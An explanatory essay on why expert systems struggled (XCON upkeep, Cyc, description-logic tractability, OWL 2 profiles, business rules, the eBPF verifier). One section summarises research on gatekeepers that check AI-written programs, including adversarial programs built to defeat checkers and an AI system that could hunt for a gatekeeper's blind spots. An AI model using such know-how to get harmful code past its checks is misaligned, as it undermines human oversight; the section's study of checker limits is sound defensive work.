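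The program later improved. According to Middlesex University's lecture page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95–98% accuracy and estimated savings of $25 million a year. The page does not explain how these figures were calculated, so the savings in particular should be treated as a rough estimate. But Soloway and colleagues also described XCON's performance as satisfactory in 1987, when their concern was how hard the program had become to change.

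### Twelve changes per working day

Soloway and colleagues report that about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year. That is roughly 12 rules per working day. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, give DEC's estimate as 40–50%. The lower figure would mean about 10 changes per working day.

It isn't clear whether "changed" includes new rules. If XCON grew from 2,500 to 6,200 rules over about four years, it gained more than 900 a year, so nearly a third of the changes might have been additions. Either way, someone had to work out the content of each new or altered rule and check that it did not break an existing configuration.

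DEC responded by developing a new rule language, RIME, and using it to write a successor to XCON, called XCON-in-RIME. Wright and colleagues say that XCON's product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain, and that DEC found ways to divide the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise. While DEC was still writing XCON-in-RIME, Soloway and colleagues assessed whether it would be easier to maintain. Their study is therefore evidence of how serious DEC thought the problem was, but weaker evidence that the rewrite solved it.

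### What upkeep depends on

XCON's history suggests a rough formula for the yearly cost of maintaining a knowledge base:

upkeep ≈ N × r × c + I

Here N is the number of rules, r is the fraction that change each year, c is the average work needed to change one rule on its own, and I is the extra work caused by interactions between rules. If each change takes half a working day, XCON's 3,100 changes a year would take 1,550 days, or about six full-time people, before counting interactions. A knowledge base of MYCIN's size, with 450 rules, would need less than half of one person's time at the same rate of change.

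The first part of the formula has reasonable support. Wright and colleagues attribute XCON's maintenance expense to the rate of change combined with the number of rules. They saw similar rates for certain products at the telephone company AT&T, where they built a similar program. Both companies kept changing what they sold, so r was high whatever language the engineers used. But nobody in these accounts measured c, and two companies' configuration programs are a small sample. In *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987) called their program one of very few rule-based expert systems ever to go into operation, so there was little maintenance experience to study.

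The same formula predicts modest costs where knowledge changes slowly. This may partly explain why some expert systems lasted even though the market analysts had forecast in the 1980s never appeared. Gaines cites one that monitored fermentation at a plant owned by the drug company Eli Lilly. Within a few weeks the plant's expert was satisfied that it reached the same conclusions he would have, and it saved him 40 hours a month. After he retired in 1993, the company could no longer easily ask him about cases the rules had missed.

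Interactions between rules are harder to quantify. Engineers chose rules partly because they expected them to be easy to change. Feigenbaum says his group adopted rules in the 1960s, after new knowledge began accumulating so fast that its chemistry program, DENDRAL, was becoming rigid. He also warned that rules cannot make knowledge modular if the subject itself is not.

*OPS-5 Rules*, a lecture page from the University of Texas at Austin, gives an invented rule in XCON's style that shows how rules can depend on one another. The rule applies when there is a goal to assign a power supply and the cabinet needs more than 5 amps and has more than 7 units of space. It adds a particular power supply, deletes the goal, subtracts 7 from the available space, and sets a new goal to deal with the power cord. If DEC switched to a supply that took up 9 units, an engineer would have to change the number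 in two places and then check every later rule that needed space in the cabinet. If someone renamed the power-cord goal in this rule alone, the program would still add the supply, but none of the rules for cords would run.

A new rule can also affect an old one that nobody has edited. When two rules applied and one used all the facts the other did plus more, XCON's language ran the more specific one. This made exceptions easy to add, but an exception with overly broad conditions could stop a correct general rule from running.

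In 1980, an average of three rules could run immediately after any XCON rule. By 1987, XCON had about eight times as many rules. If the average stayed at three, the number of possible transitions between rules also grew about eightfold, but if each rule could still lead to the same fraction of the rule base, it grew about 64-fold. McDermott had grouped rules by subtask from the beginning, which should have kept the growth closer to eightfold.

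The evidence on interactions between rules is mixed. McDermott reported that in 1980 his team added two unplanned abilities with virtually no change to the existing rules. Seven years later, Soloway and colleagues wrote that XCON was becoming harder to change. Yen, Juang and MacGregor argue in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* that large rule bases are also hard to maintain because engineers usually do not specify what a rule is for, so others find it hard to understand and modify. Interactions probably added to the work of maintaining XCON, but these accounts do not show how much, or whether that work grew faster than the number of rules.

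### Easier upkeep in a more restricted language

AT&T's program PROSE is evidence against the idea that restricted expressivity caused the maintenance problem. If it had, a more restricted language should have made the problem worse. PROSE configured telephone equipment using C-Classic, a language with only a few ways to describe a product. C-Classic had no general "or" and no "not", partly because leaving them out kept its reasoning efficient. Wright and colleagues nevertheless say they had no major problems describing AT&T's products.

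C-Classic also checked descriptions for contradictions. For example, one shelf of equipment had seven slots for two kinds of circuit pack, so PROSE could reject an order for five of one kind and three of the other. Engineers received similar warnings when they entered inconsistent product knowledge, often before they ran the program. With a little help, product experts could read the descriptions and correct misunderstandings. PROSE used the same descriptions to create orders and to check orders that customers had written themselves.

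AT&T's products still changed just as often, and Wright and colleagues complain that they could not control the timing. They add that a program of this kind is of little use if it cannot handle a new product when it goes on sale. The restricted language seems to have reduced the work per change, but this is the builders' own account, and it gives no figures for maintenance time. PROSE also went outside the restricted language, since its rule about the seven slots used a calculation that C-Classic supported through a connection to ordinary program code.

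The 1980 rewrite of XCON in a richer language reduced the number of rules, while AT&T credited a simpler language with making rules easier to maintain. Both new languages suited the product knowledge better than the old ones, but people still had to supply that knowledge.

### Cyc

Lenat and colleagues proposed a very different solution in 1986. They planned to spend a decade building Cyc, a huge knowledge base of everyday facts and rules of thumb about the world. They named brittleness and the amount of human labour as the two main limits on large software, and hypothesised that enough common sense might overcome both.

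General knowledge and analogies to similar problems were supposed to make programs less brittle when they met unforeseen problems. A medical program with common sense might, for example, identify what was missing from MYCIN's advice about cholera. The same abilities were also supposed to make new knowledge easier to enter. An engineer might tell such a program that a new disk drive was like an existing one except for its size, and the program would infer its other properties.

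In a later account, Lenat (1995) explains that the hand-written knowledge was meant as a starting point. Once Cyc had enough of it, it would be able to collect more by reading text and by machine learning, beginning in the mid-1990s. He and Mary Shepherd started work in 1984, believing they had little chance of success but no alternative. They had to represent causes, time, space, beliefs, intentions and emotions, among other things, and build tools that let dozens of people enter knowledge.

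Cycorp, the company that sells Cyc, says in *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) that a large team had spent 35 years "painstakingly" turning common sense into tens of millions of formal rules. Cycorp presents this knowledge base as a major source of Cyc's power. It contrasts Cyc with machine learning, which in its view finds correlations instead of causes, needs a lot of training data, and cannot explain its results.

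Critics can reasonably reply that the 1986 proposal promised to remove the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, but 35 years of painstaking work by a large team looks more like an example of it. Showing that Cyc overcame brittleness would require tests on problems its builders had not foreseen, not just a large knowledge base. Language models have since learned a great deal of everyday knowledge from text without a hand-written foundation, which counts against Lenat's belief that there was no alternative to writing one.

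Cyc is also close to a test of lifting the restrictions on an expert system while still writing its knowledge by hand. Its builders tried to represent causes, time and space, which Buchanan had said the languages of 1981 handled poorly, and they didn't limit the system to one subject. The work still took a large team decades. The comparison is imperfect because Cyc's goal was far more ambitious than XCON's, but it fits the evidence from META-DENDRAL and PROSE that the bottleneck came mainly from writing knowledge by hand.

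Common sense has the advantage of changing slowly. People will still need water next year, whereas DEC might have replaced half its product rules by then. But Cyc is so large that even a low rate of change could mean a lot of work. If it has 10 million rules and one in a thousand needs revision each year, its staff must revise 10,000 rules a year, about three times as many as XCON's staff did. DEC would also still have had to update its own rules if it had used Cyc, because nobody can work out from general knowledge which components a company will sell next year or how they fit together.

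## Why a less expressive language allows stronger guarantees

The designers of C-Classic left out a general "or" and "not" partly to keep its reasoning efficient. *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Levesque and Brachman, 1985) explains why this works. The more people can express in a language, the harder it generally is to determine what follows from statements in it. A designer who wants a program to reach every correct conclusion in a predictable time may therefore have to limit what people can tell it.

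### Leaving things unsaid

First-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some", is at the expressive end of this trade-off. No program can always determine whether one first-order statement follows from others. Removing "all" and "some" makes the problem solvable, but computer scientists strongly believe that the worst cases still take an impractical amount of time.

Levesque and Brachman's explanation is that an expressive language lets people leave things unsaid. "Bill or George is a parent of Sue" is useful to someone who doesn't know which one is, but a program using it has to consider both possibilities. An ordinary database cannot store such a sentence, so a program can answer many questions just by looking things up.

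Their example is a university database that lists two computer science courses, numbered 248 and 373. A program can count the courses by counting the entries. If someone then adds that 148 or 149 or both are computer science courses, and that 373 is the only computer science course with an odd number, there must be three courses, because 149 is odd and so 148 must be the third. To work this out, the program has to rule out a case, and the number of cases can double with each "or". Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *KR & R*, give an example where 30 either-or statements about equations leave about a billion (2³⁰) sets of equations to solve.

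A program could instead give up after a fixed time and answer "unknown". Levesque and Brachman accept that this is better than never answering, but object that nobody could then say in general which questions the program would answer, because that would depend on the details of its search as well as on what it had been told. They had in mind a robot that consults its knowledge base before acting, for example to find its umbrella. Such a robot has to rely on getting a correct answer in time, which a restricted language can provide.

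### Two languages that differ by one construct

*The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages* (Brachman and Levesque, 1984) shows how much a small restriction can matter. It compares two languages for describing types of things. FL has four constructs, and FL⁻ has all but the last.

| Construct | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AND | (AND adult male person) | A man |
| ALL | (ALL child doctor) | Something whose children, if any, are all doctors |
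| SOME | (SOME child) | Something with at least one child |
| RESTR (FL only) | (RESTR child male) | A male child, or son |

The task is to decide whether one description *subsumes* another, meaning that everything that fits the second must also fit the first. For example, "person" subsumes "person whose children are all doctors". Programs use this test to arrange concepts in a hierarchy and to recognise when a new case falls under a known concept.

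In FL⁻, a program can test whether description A subsumes description B in three steps:

1. Remove nested ANDs, so that each description becomes a simple list of conditions.
2. Combine all the ALL conditions about the same relation. "All children are female" and "all children are doctors" become "all children are female doctors".
3. Look for a match in B for every condition in A. A simple type or a SOME condition needs an identical partner. An ALL condition needs an ALL condition about the same relation, and the program compares their contents by the same three steps.

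Suppose A is "person all of whose children are doctors" and B is "rich person all of whose children are female and all of whose children are doctors with a specialty". After step 2, B contains "all children are female doctors with a specialty". Step 3 finds "person" in B, then finds "doctor" among the conditions on the children, so A subsumes B. Brachman and Levesque prove that this procedure is always correct and that its running time grows at most with the square of the descriptions' length.

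RESTR breaks this method because it allows conditions that only work in combination. Consider a person who meets two conditions:

- all of their children who have a friend are rich
- all of their children whose friends are all doctors are rich

If every child of a person who has a friend is rich, and every child whose friends are all doctors is rich, then all of the person's children are rich. A child with a friend is rich by the first condition. A child with no friends is rich by the second, because "all of their friends are doctors" is trivially true of someone who has none. Neither condition alone implies the conclusion, so a program that matches conditions one at a time would miss it. The program has to split the children into cases, even though FL has no word for "or" or "not".

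Brachman and Levesque prove that a fast subsumption test for FL is unlikely to exist. They give a quick way to translate sentences of propositional logic, which combines simple statements using "and", "or" and "not", into FL descriptions. One sentence implies another exactly when the second sentence's description subsumes the first's. Roughly, whether a child has a friend of type *p* represents whether the statement *p* is true, so the children cover every combination of true and false. A fast test for FL would therefore also give a fast way to check whether a set of propositional statements can all be true together. Nobody knows a fast method for that problem, and most computer scientists believe there is none.

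They call this change a "computational cliff". However, FL⁻ can gain both "at least *n*" and chains of relations, which together are enough to describe a person with at least two grandchildren, and still have a fast test. How hard the test is depends on which constructs a language has, as well as on how many. In *The Complexity of Existential Quantification in Concept Languages*, Donini, Hollunder and colleagues (1991) trace one group of hard cases to constructs that contain some form of "or". They also find that adding "not" to FL⁻ puts the problem in a class that computer scientists believe is harder still.

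Nebel, Wölfl and Ragni note in *KRR* that the fast test for FL⁻ applies only when there is no separate list of definitions. Real knowledge bases give names to descriptions and use those names in other descriptions, and replacing every name with its definition can make a short description extremely long. Nebel (1988) concluded that reasoning about definitions is intractable in any system with a non-trivial description language. A system that must answer quickly in every case would therefore need a very small language.

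### Knowledge that ends up outside the language

Doyle and Patil (1991), in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, object that such small languages defeat their own purpose. People still need the knowledge the language cannot express, so they put it elsewhere, where the guarantee does not cover it.

For example, a legally employable person in the United States is someone of employable age who is either a citizen or a legal immigrant. A language without "or" cannot define this concept. The user can still enter "legally employable person" as a primitive, which is a name without a full definition. But if the user describes a citizen of employable age, the program will not classify that person as legally employable. Every answer the program gives may still be correct for the definitions it has, even though it lacks a full definition of a legally employable person.

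Doyle and Patil drew on experience with NIKL, a description language of this general kind. Researchers had used NIKL to rewrite ABEL, a program that explained disorders of the body's acid and salt balance. NIKL could automatically classify fewer than a third of ABEL's concepts. This fraction overstates the effect of the restrictions, because some of the other concepts were natural kinds, such as "dog" or "shock", which have no exact definition in any language. Doyle and Patil do not say how many of the other concepts were natural kinds.

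NIKL also let users attach notes that its classifier ignored. A user could define "happy" as a primitive kind of emotional state, then add notes that "happy" and "unhappy" never overlap and together cover all emotional states. The classifier merged "unhappy" with "emotional state" because only the notes, which seem to define "unhappy" as "not happy", distinguished the two.

Different users also invented different workarounds. ABEL and XPLAIN, a program that explained treatment with the heart drug digitalis, originally represented causes the same way and could share tools, including one for generating English text. After separate teams rewrote the programs in NIKL, which could not express much of what they needed, the two were no longer compatible.

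These are serious drawbacks, but NIKL is an imperfect test of the trade-off. Its designers had mostly dropped constructs because they were poorly defined, without first working out which omissions would keep classification fast. Its classifier was also incomplete and could take exponential time in the worst case. NIKL's users therefore had many of the disadvantages of a restricted language without the full guarantee that was supposed to justify them. In practice the classifier was fast, partly because it had so little to classify. Doyle and Patil attribute its speed to the large number of primitives.

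Doyle and Patil prefer an expressive language, even if some answers come late or not at all. They suggest that designers could limit a troublesome construct instead of banning it, for example by allowing only a few short "or" statements. They also point out that a user can interrupt a slow program, and that a worst-case guarantee may matter little when a missed answer does little harm.

### The answer from later description logics

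Researchers later developed a large family of description logics, which are languages for defining concepts with a precise logical meaning. *A Four-Valued Semantics for Frame-Based Description Languages* (Patel-Schneider, 1986) had already proposed keeping an expressive language and weakening its logic, so that fewer conclusions follow and a program can find them all quickly. Most later work kept the ordinary logic and offered languages that differed in expressiveness.

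OWL 2, which the World Wide Web Consortium published as a standard in 2009, is a good example. Its main version, OWL 2 DL, includes "or", "not" and much else that FL⁻ lacks. A program can always settle whether one concept subsumes another, but the worst cases can take more than exponential time. The standard also defines three smaller languages, called profiles:

- **OWL 2 EL** leaves out "or", general "not" and ALL. It keeps a stronger form of SOME, as in "has a child who is a doctor". Programs can classify even large sets of definitions in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of their size.
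- **OWL 2 QL** lets a program turn questions about a large collection of data into ordinary database queries.
- **OWL 2 RL** lets a program do its reasoning with if-then rules.

This answers much of Doyle and Patil's objection. A user who needs "or" can leave the EL profile without leaving OWL 2, so the definition keeps a standard meaning and other people's software can still use it. A program can also check whether a file stays within a profile, so users know when they have given up the guarantee of faster reasoning. But OWL 2 still can't express some knowledge, including one of Doyle and Patil's examples, the weight of a shipment, because it has no way to add up the weights of the items.

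The two sides disagreed less than it might seem. Levesque and Brachman had said that no single language was best and that each represented a different point on the trade-off. Doyle and Patil likewise argued that no language could be both expressive enough and fast enough for every application. The profiles let developers choose a point on that trade-off for each application.

### From descriptions to programs

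Doyle and Patil compared restricted knowledge languages to an attempt to prevent bugs by designing a programming language that guarantees correct execution, which they thought was impossible. A 1953 theorem by Henry Rice supports them for languages that can express any computation. It shows that no checker can always tell correctly whether a program has a given property, if the property depends only on what the program computes and some programs have it while others don't.

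No checker can always tell whether a program will eventually print "hello", because such a checker could solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this in every case. To find out whether some program M stops, we could write a new program that runs M silently and then prints "hello". The new program prints "hello" if and only if M stops, so the checker's answer would tell us whether M stops.

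Rice's theorem does not rule out checking particular programs. For example, we can tell that a program with no print instruction will not print anything. The theorem also leaves open whether a checker could recognise every safe program, or every unsafe one, if it were allowed to run forever on the others.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) addresses that question for AI agents. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper has a rulebook, and every approval or rejection needs a certificate, which is finite evidence that a verifier can check. For instance, "this program opens the safe at step 500" is a certificate of a violation, because the verifier can check it by running the program for 500 steps. The table gives the results for three requirements, and for a version of the first with a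 time limit of T steps.

| Requirement | Can a rulebook cover every violation? | Can a rulebook cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program received | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Do not open the safe in the first T steps | Yes | Yes |

Observing a program can prove that it broke the rule "never open the safe", but can't prove that it will always obey, because it might open the safe at the next step. Secrecy is harder to check. If one version of the report has an extra line, the other version may be about to publish the same line, and an observer can't always tell a slow program from one that will publish nothing more. It is also hard to check that a program answers every request, because a late answer may still arrive and there are infinitely many possible requests.

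One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that looks for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so certifying that the program never opens the safe would amount to proving the conjecture. A test run of a million steps found nothing wrong. A program based on the false claim that every square is below one million failed the same kind of test at step 1,001.

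These results suggest that people should, where possible, require something a program visibly does. "Call the audit function before writing any file" is one such requirement, because once a program has done this, no later action can undo it. Pérez-Acle proves that a rulebook can cover every program in a category defined by visible behaviour only if a finite record of that behaviour is enough to show that a program belongs to the category.

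### A longer rulebook does not close the gap

A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts anything that violates the specification, although it may reject things that comply. Pérez-Acle proves that every sound rulebook whose verifier is *n* bits long omits some compliant program that is also about *n* bits long, and gives a way to construct it. For the rule about the safe, the program does the following:

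> Search for a certificate from this rulebook that I am safe. If I find one, open the safe.

If the rulebook certified this program, the program would find the certificate and open the safe, so the rulebook would not be sound. A sound rulebook therefore never certifies it, and the program searches forever without opening the safe, which makes it safe but uncertified. If we add a special rule to approve it, the same construction gives another program that the new rulebook does not certify. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple sound checkers, and each program consisted of the checker's own code plus fewer than 1,000 characters.

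A time limit makes exact checking possible. To find out whether a program opens the safe within T steps, a gatekeeper can run it for T steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. Pérez-Acle shows that reading the code cannot always be quicker, using a program that runs the gatekeeper's checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes well before the limit, its prediction is wrong. An always-correct checker must therefore take roughly T steps on at least one program, which can be very short.

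Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a checker can settle every question about them, but this is little help in practice. A program with *m* bits of memory can be in 2^*m* states, and an always-correct checker may need on the order of 2^*m* steps, which is about 10³⁰ for only 100 bits.

### What a checker can still guarantee

A gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program correctly. Pérez-Acle distinguishes programs that it must admit, because somebody needs them, from programs that it may admit because they are safe. If O is the first set, P is the second, and A is the set of programs the gatekeeper actually admits, it needs

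O ⊆ A ⊆ P

The gatekeeper admits everything it must and nothing unsafe. A gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can do this exactly when some set A between O and P has a membership test that always finishes. For example, A might contain only programs with no instruction to open the safe. Linux follows the same general approach with small programs loaded into the core of the operating system. Its verifier admits only those it can show to be safe.

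The restriction also excludes the safe programs outside A. Pérez-Acle measured this loss for simple lists on very small models of programs. A list of models that contained no forbidden action admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. Many of the safe models it excluded contained a forbidden action that they could never reach. For secrecy, the share admitted by a similarly crude list fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. These losses were avoidable, because a better checker could have classified all of these models exactly.

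A designer who wants a guarantee may have to give up some useful programs. In an expressive language, people can write almost anything, but a sound checker will reject some safe programs. In a less expressive language, checking is easier or even unnecessary, but people can't write some useful programs. For instance, a language without open-ended loops ensures that every program stops, but it can't express a server that waits for requests indefinitely. Even in such a language, some questions about programs remain undecidable, because a program that stops on every input may still have infinitely many possible inputs.

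When the checker for the rich language rejects a safe program, the user can often rewrite it in a form the checker accepts, for example by removing a forbidden action that the program never reaches. If a task needs something the poor language lacks, rewriting the program won't help, and users may turn to unchecked code outside the language, as NIKL's users did. However, a very small language may need only a simple checker, which is easier to get right.

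### Worst cases and adversaries

These theorems concern the worst case, and Pérez-Acle's simulations suggest that the worst case is rare among ordinary programs. Of 2.2 million random programs with 4 to 24 instructions, 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test wrongly passed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, while a 32-step test wrongly passed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more caught every unsafe program, whatever its length. In a separate run on all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small language, sound methods could determine whether a program was safe in 98.2% of cases, and they never made a mistake.

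Secrecy was again harder. However long the test ran, it wrongly rejected some compliant programs, up to 0.37%. These programs published the same endless report at different speeds for the two secrets, so whenever the test stopped, more of the report had been published for one secret than for the other.

Random sequences of instructions are not much like the programs that people or AI systems write, so these percentages should not be applied to real agents. But they support Pérez-Acle's conclusion that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. In another simulation, each of eight checkers was tested at eight time limits against a program written to defeat it. The checker that ran the program for the full time was always right. The other seven, including one that ran it for half the time and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction, were always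 wrong. The adversarial programs were only a few hundred characters long.

This affects how far Doyle and Patil's argument applies to AI safety. They were right that a medical knowledge base can often tolerate a bad worst case, because nobody writes definitions of diseases to defeat the classifier. The same is true of an AI system that makes only honest mistakes, and a reasonably long test run might catch most of those. But a system that knew how a gatekeeper worked and was trying to get a harmful program past it could look for the rare program on which the gatekeeper fails. A sound checker would still reject that program, because soundness does not depend on who wrote a program or why.

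## Why expert systems lost ground and other restricted languages did not

A guarantee helps only while people keep using the system that provides it. Companies gave up most of the early commercial expert systems within a few years. Other restricted languages have kept or gained users, including some that their designers restricted for safety or security, so restriction does not always drive users away. Comparing the two groups helps separate the effects of restriction from expert systems' other problems.

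### What became of the early systems

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, followed up the first wave of commercial systems, built in the early and mid-1980s. Gill used a telephone survey to trace an important subset of the applications listed in a 1987 catalogue and gathered detailed information on each. By 1992 companies had abandoned most of these systems or let them fall into disuse, but about a third were still thriving.

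Gill's analysis suggests that expert systems lost ground mainly for managerial reasons, rather than because of poor technical performance or poor economic results. Users did not accept the system, the company could not keep its developers, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities changed.

The survival rate is hard to interpret. *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, 2002) describes Gill's systems as initially reported successes, so the rate for all expert systems was probably lower. But companies would also have stopped using some of their ordinary software from 1987 by 1992. New expert systems also kept appearing. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 in use, and 97% of the papers it covered had come out since 1986.

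The companies that sold expert-system tools did worse than many of the systems. Gaines reproduces a 1985 forecast that yearly sales of expert systems would rise from $74 million to $810 million by 1990, within an AI market worth $4.2 billion. According to Gill, a predicted $4 billion market turned out to be about a tenth of that size. Teknowledge, which came out of Feigenbaum's group at Stanford, expected sales of $3–6 million in 1983. Its revenue in 2000 was about $12 million, which barely kept pace with inflation.

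### Upkeep and the people who did it

Upkeep is the explanation that best fits XCON's history. The Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018) is the transcript of a meeting where founders and observers of the industry debated why it had declined. Feigenbaum recalled that in 1987 he asked the president of Fujitsu Laboratories what message about expert systems to take back to the United States, and the president answered that it was too hard to get the knowledge.

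Feigenbaum also said that maintaining XCON cost DEC $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars, about a ninth of the $25 million a year that XCON reportedly saved. If both figures are roughly right, DEC had good reason to keep paying.

Upkeep can end a system even when it costs very little, as happened with a much smaller program at Mary Kay Cosmetics. *Death of an expert system* (Vedder, Van Dyke and Prybutok, 2002) describes how the company used the program to choose packaging. Some products discolour or leak through certain materials, so a team from marketing, chemistry, engineering and other departments used to spend six weeks or more settling on a package. Graduate students at the University of North Texas built the expert system with an $11,000 grant from the company. One team member had expected it to need about 500 rules, but it needed just over 40.

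Mary Kay's program cut about four weeks from the process, and nobody reported a design flaw in any package developed with it. The team soon met only to approve the program's recommendations. But when the team needed new rules, nobody at the company knew how to add them. Mary Kay had not trained anyone to maintain the program, and its IT department had played little or no part in the project. The director of package design, who had championed the program, had left, and nobody took over that role. The team stopped using the program and went back to its old meetings.

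At XCON's rate of change, 40 rules would need about 20 changes a year. If each change took half a working day, the total would be two weeks of work a year. Mary Kay therefore lost a useful system because nobody was responsible for a small amount of work, a kind of failure Gill found to be common.

### Hardware, expectations and customers

Many early tools required Lisp, a programming language popular in AI research, and some ran only on special computers. Nurminen and colleagues, who helped build Nokia's expert systems, say the company's program for designing radio circuits never reached many users, partly because Lisp tied it to an expensive workstation. Nokia later rewrote the program's graphical interface for Windows, and people were still using that part more than a decade after the project began.

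IT departments were often unwilling to take on such software. Feigenbaum told the 2018 meeting about trying to move a system at Shell from a research group into regular use. Shell's information systems manager had already struggled to get the chief executive to approve another addition to the company's machine, and thought adding Lisp was a crazy idea.

Hardware can't be the whole explanation, however. Paul Harmon, who edited an industry newsletter, pointed out that some vendors sold tools for ordinary personal computers and mainframes, and that their market faded at about the same time.

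Early sales had also led vendors to overestimate demand. Brad Allen, of the tool vendor Inference, said the company was earning a million dollars a month almost as soon as it had a product to ship. The buyers were early adopters, and federal spending had made the market look bigger than it was. After trying the technology, many customers decided it was too expensive or they could build their own.

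The people at the meeting disagreed about the underlying cause. Lenat thought the tools were too hard to use, and recalled that Inference's customers generally began by switching off its most advanced features. Others blamed bad chief executives. Harmon argued that few companies had ever needed an expert system, a claim several founders rejected. Most speakers were explaining the failure of their own industry, so their preference for management explanations should carry less weight than Gill's similar finding.

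Relational databases became a huge industry in the same period, although they store only plain facts and are in some ways more restricted than expert systems. Denny Brown, of Teknowledge, noted that database companies shared a standard language, SQL, while expert-system companies had none. Brian McCune replied that databases had succeeded because they replaced systems that every company already had, and that standards usually follow success. On either account, limited expressivity was not enough to keep a technology from spreading. Clerks could also keep a database current by entering new records, without help from a knowledge engineer.

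### Competition from systems that learn

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives a more fundamental reason to expect expert systems to lose. Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use computing power have been the most effective by a large margin. Researchers build human knowledge into their programs because it helps in the short term, when the available computing power is roughly fixed. But the cost of computing falls exponentially, so over a slightly longer period the general methods overtake the hand-built ones.

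On this view, expert systems lost because they improved only as fast as people could write rules. *AI memories*, an analyst's recollections of the industry on Software Memories, likewise lists the inability to benefit from data among the industry's technical weaknesses. Chess is another example. Gaines noted that the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 mainly by searching huge numbers of positions, which revealed little about how people play.

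The dates fit Sutton's argument less well. Companies had dropped most of the systems in Gill's survey by 1992, when learning programs could not yet do most of this work. Mary Kay, for example, replaced its program with meetings. Harmon (2017), in *Where In the World Are Rules-Based Expert Systems*, says that most AI researchers had turned away from rules by the end of the 1980s, towards approaches with better prospects for learning. That left fewer people to improve expert systems, but researchers' interests changed well before customers could buy an alternative. Sutton's argument is therefore a better explanation of why hand-written rules never returned to the centre of AI research than of why companies stopped using them.

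The learned systems that eventually replaced expert systems were also brittle. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) describes how computer vision for driverless cars failed when snow partly covered the lane markings or a branch hid part of a sign. In one experiment, researchers put four black and white stickers on a stop sign, and the vision program classified it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. In another, changing a single pixel made a program mislabel an image.

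These failures differ from MYCIN's. The cholera patient was outside MYCIN's intended scope, whereas the vision program was meant to recognise stop signs, including ones with stickers on them. A user can read an expert system's rules to see roughly where they end, but nobody can inspect a vision program and list the images that will fool it.

Learned systems also need continuing human work. Engineers often respond to a failure by collecting more examples of the condition that caused it. Cummings doubts that this is practical when each new sensor or condition needs a large amount of data. Her examples show that replacing hand-written rules with learning did not in itself remove brittleness, but they are from 2021 or earlier, so they are not evidence of how often current systems fail.

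### What survived

Many parts of expert-system technology survived under other names. Harmon told the 2018 meeting that several of the old tool vendors had turned to business-rule engines, which apply an organisation's written policies automatically. At one point the bank Wells Fargo had about 300 people working on such rules. Neuron Data, which made the software behind Mary Kay's program, became Blaze Software and, according to Software Memories, was eventually owned by the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac. Other companies added rules to their existing products. Feigenbaum recalled that some Oracle employees came to one of his tutorials in the mid-1980s and decided by the afternoon coffee break that they could put the technology inside their database.

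Programs for configuring and designing products also lasted. One of Nokia's could lay out a boiler plant with thousands of components. When an engineer changed one part, the program recalculated everything that depended on it, rather like a three-dimensional spreadsheet. Nokia spun it off into a separate company in 1989, and a Windows version was still available when Nurminen and colleagues wrote about it.

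Business rules suit this technology because somebody has already decided the rules. An engineer can start from a loan policy or a tax code, which Harmon called a very easy kind of knowledge to capture. MATIAS, a program that Nokia built for a Finnish bank, had a few thousand if-then rules about farming loans, most of them based on existing documents. Nurminen and colleagues studied eight systems, and MATIAS was the only one in which if-then rules worked well in regular use, though even it was hard to maintain. Learning from data is also less of a threat here, because past loans do not show what the bank has decided to require from next month's applicants.

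### eBPF and the Linux kernel

eBPF lets developers run small programs inside the kernel, the core of Linux, to monitor the machine or filter network traffic, for example. A mistake in the kernel can crash the whole machine, so Linux checks each program before loading it. Trail of Bits' *Harnessing the eBPF Verifier* (2023) lists the intended guarantees: the program will not crash the kernel, will finish within a time limit, and will not leak information to processes without special privileges.

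The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* describes the check in two steps. The verifier examines the program's structure and rejects it if, for instance, it contains instructions that the program can never reach. It then follows every possible path from the first instruction and tracks what kind of value each register holds. (Registers are small storage slots in a processor.)

For example, say register R1 holds a pointer, the address of some data. If the program copies R1 into R2, the verifier records that R2 also holds a pointer. If the program instead adds R1 to itself and puts the result in R2, the verifier records that R2 holds an ordinary number, because adding two addresses does not produce a valid address. *SafeBPF* (2024) explains that the verifier will then reject the program if a later instruction uses R2 as an address.

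The verifier also rejects some safe programs. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) gives three reasons:

- Following every path takes too much work for some programs.
- Developers write in languages such as C, and the compiler that translates their code may produce instructions that the verifier cannot analyse.
- The verifier has bugs.

Developers therefore have to learn how the verifier works and rewrite correct code only to satisfy it.

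Whether the BPF verifier accepts a program can depend on how the program is compiled. In *BPF verifier complexity limit*, the developer viveksb007 compiled the same program in two ways, using a loop that called a helper containing another loop. When the compiler merged the helper into the main program, the result had 38 instructions, but the verifier rejected it after exceeding its limit of one million processed instructions. When the helper stayed separate, the program had 43 instructions, and the verifier accepted it after processing 6,742.

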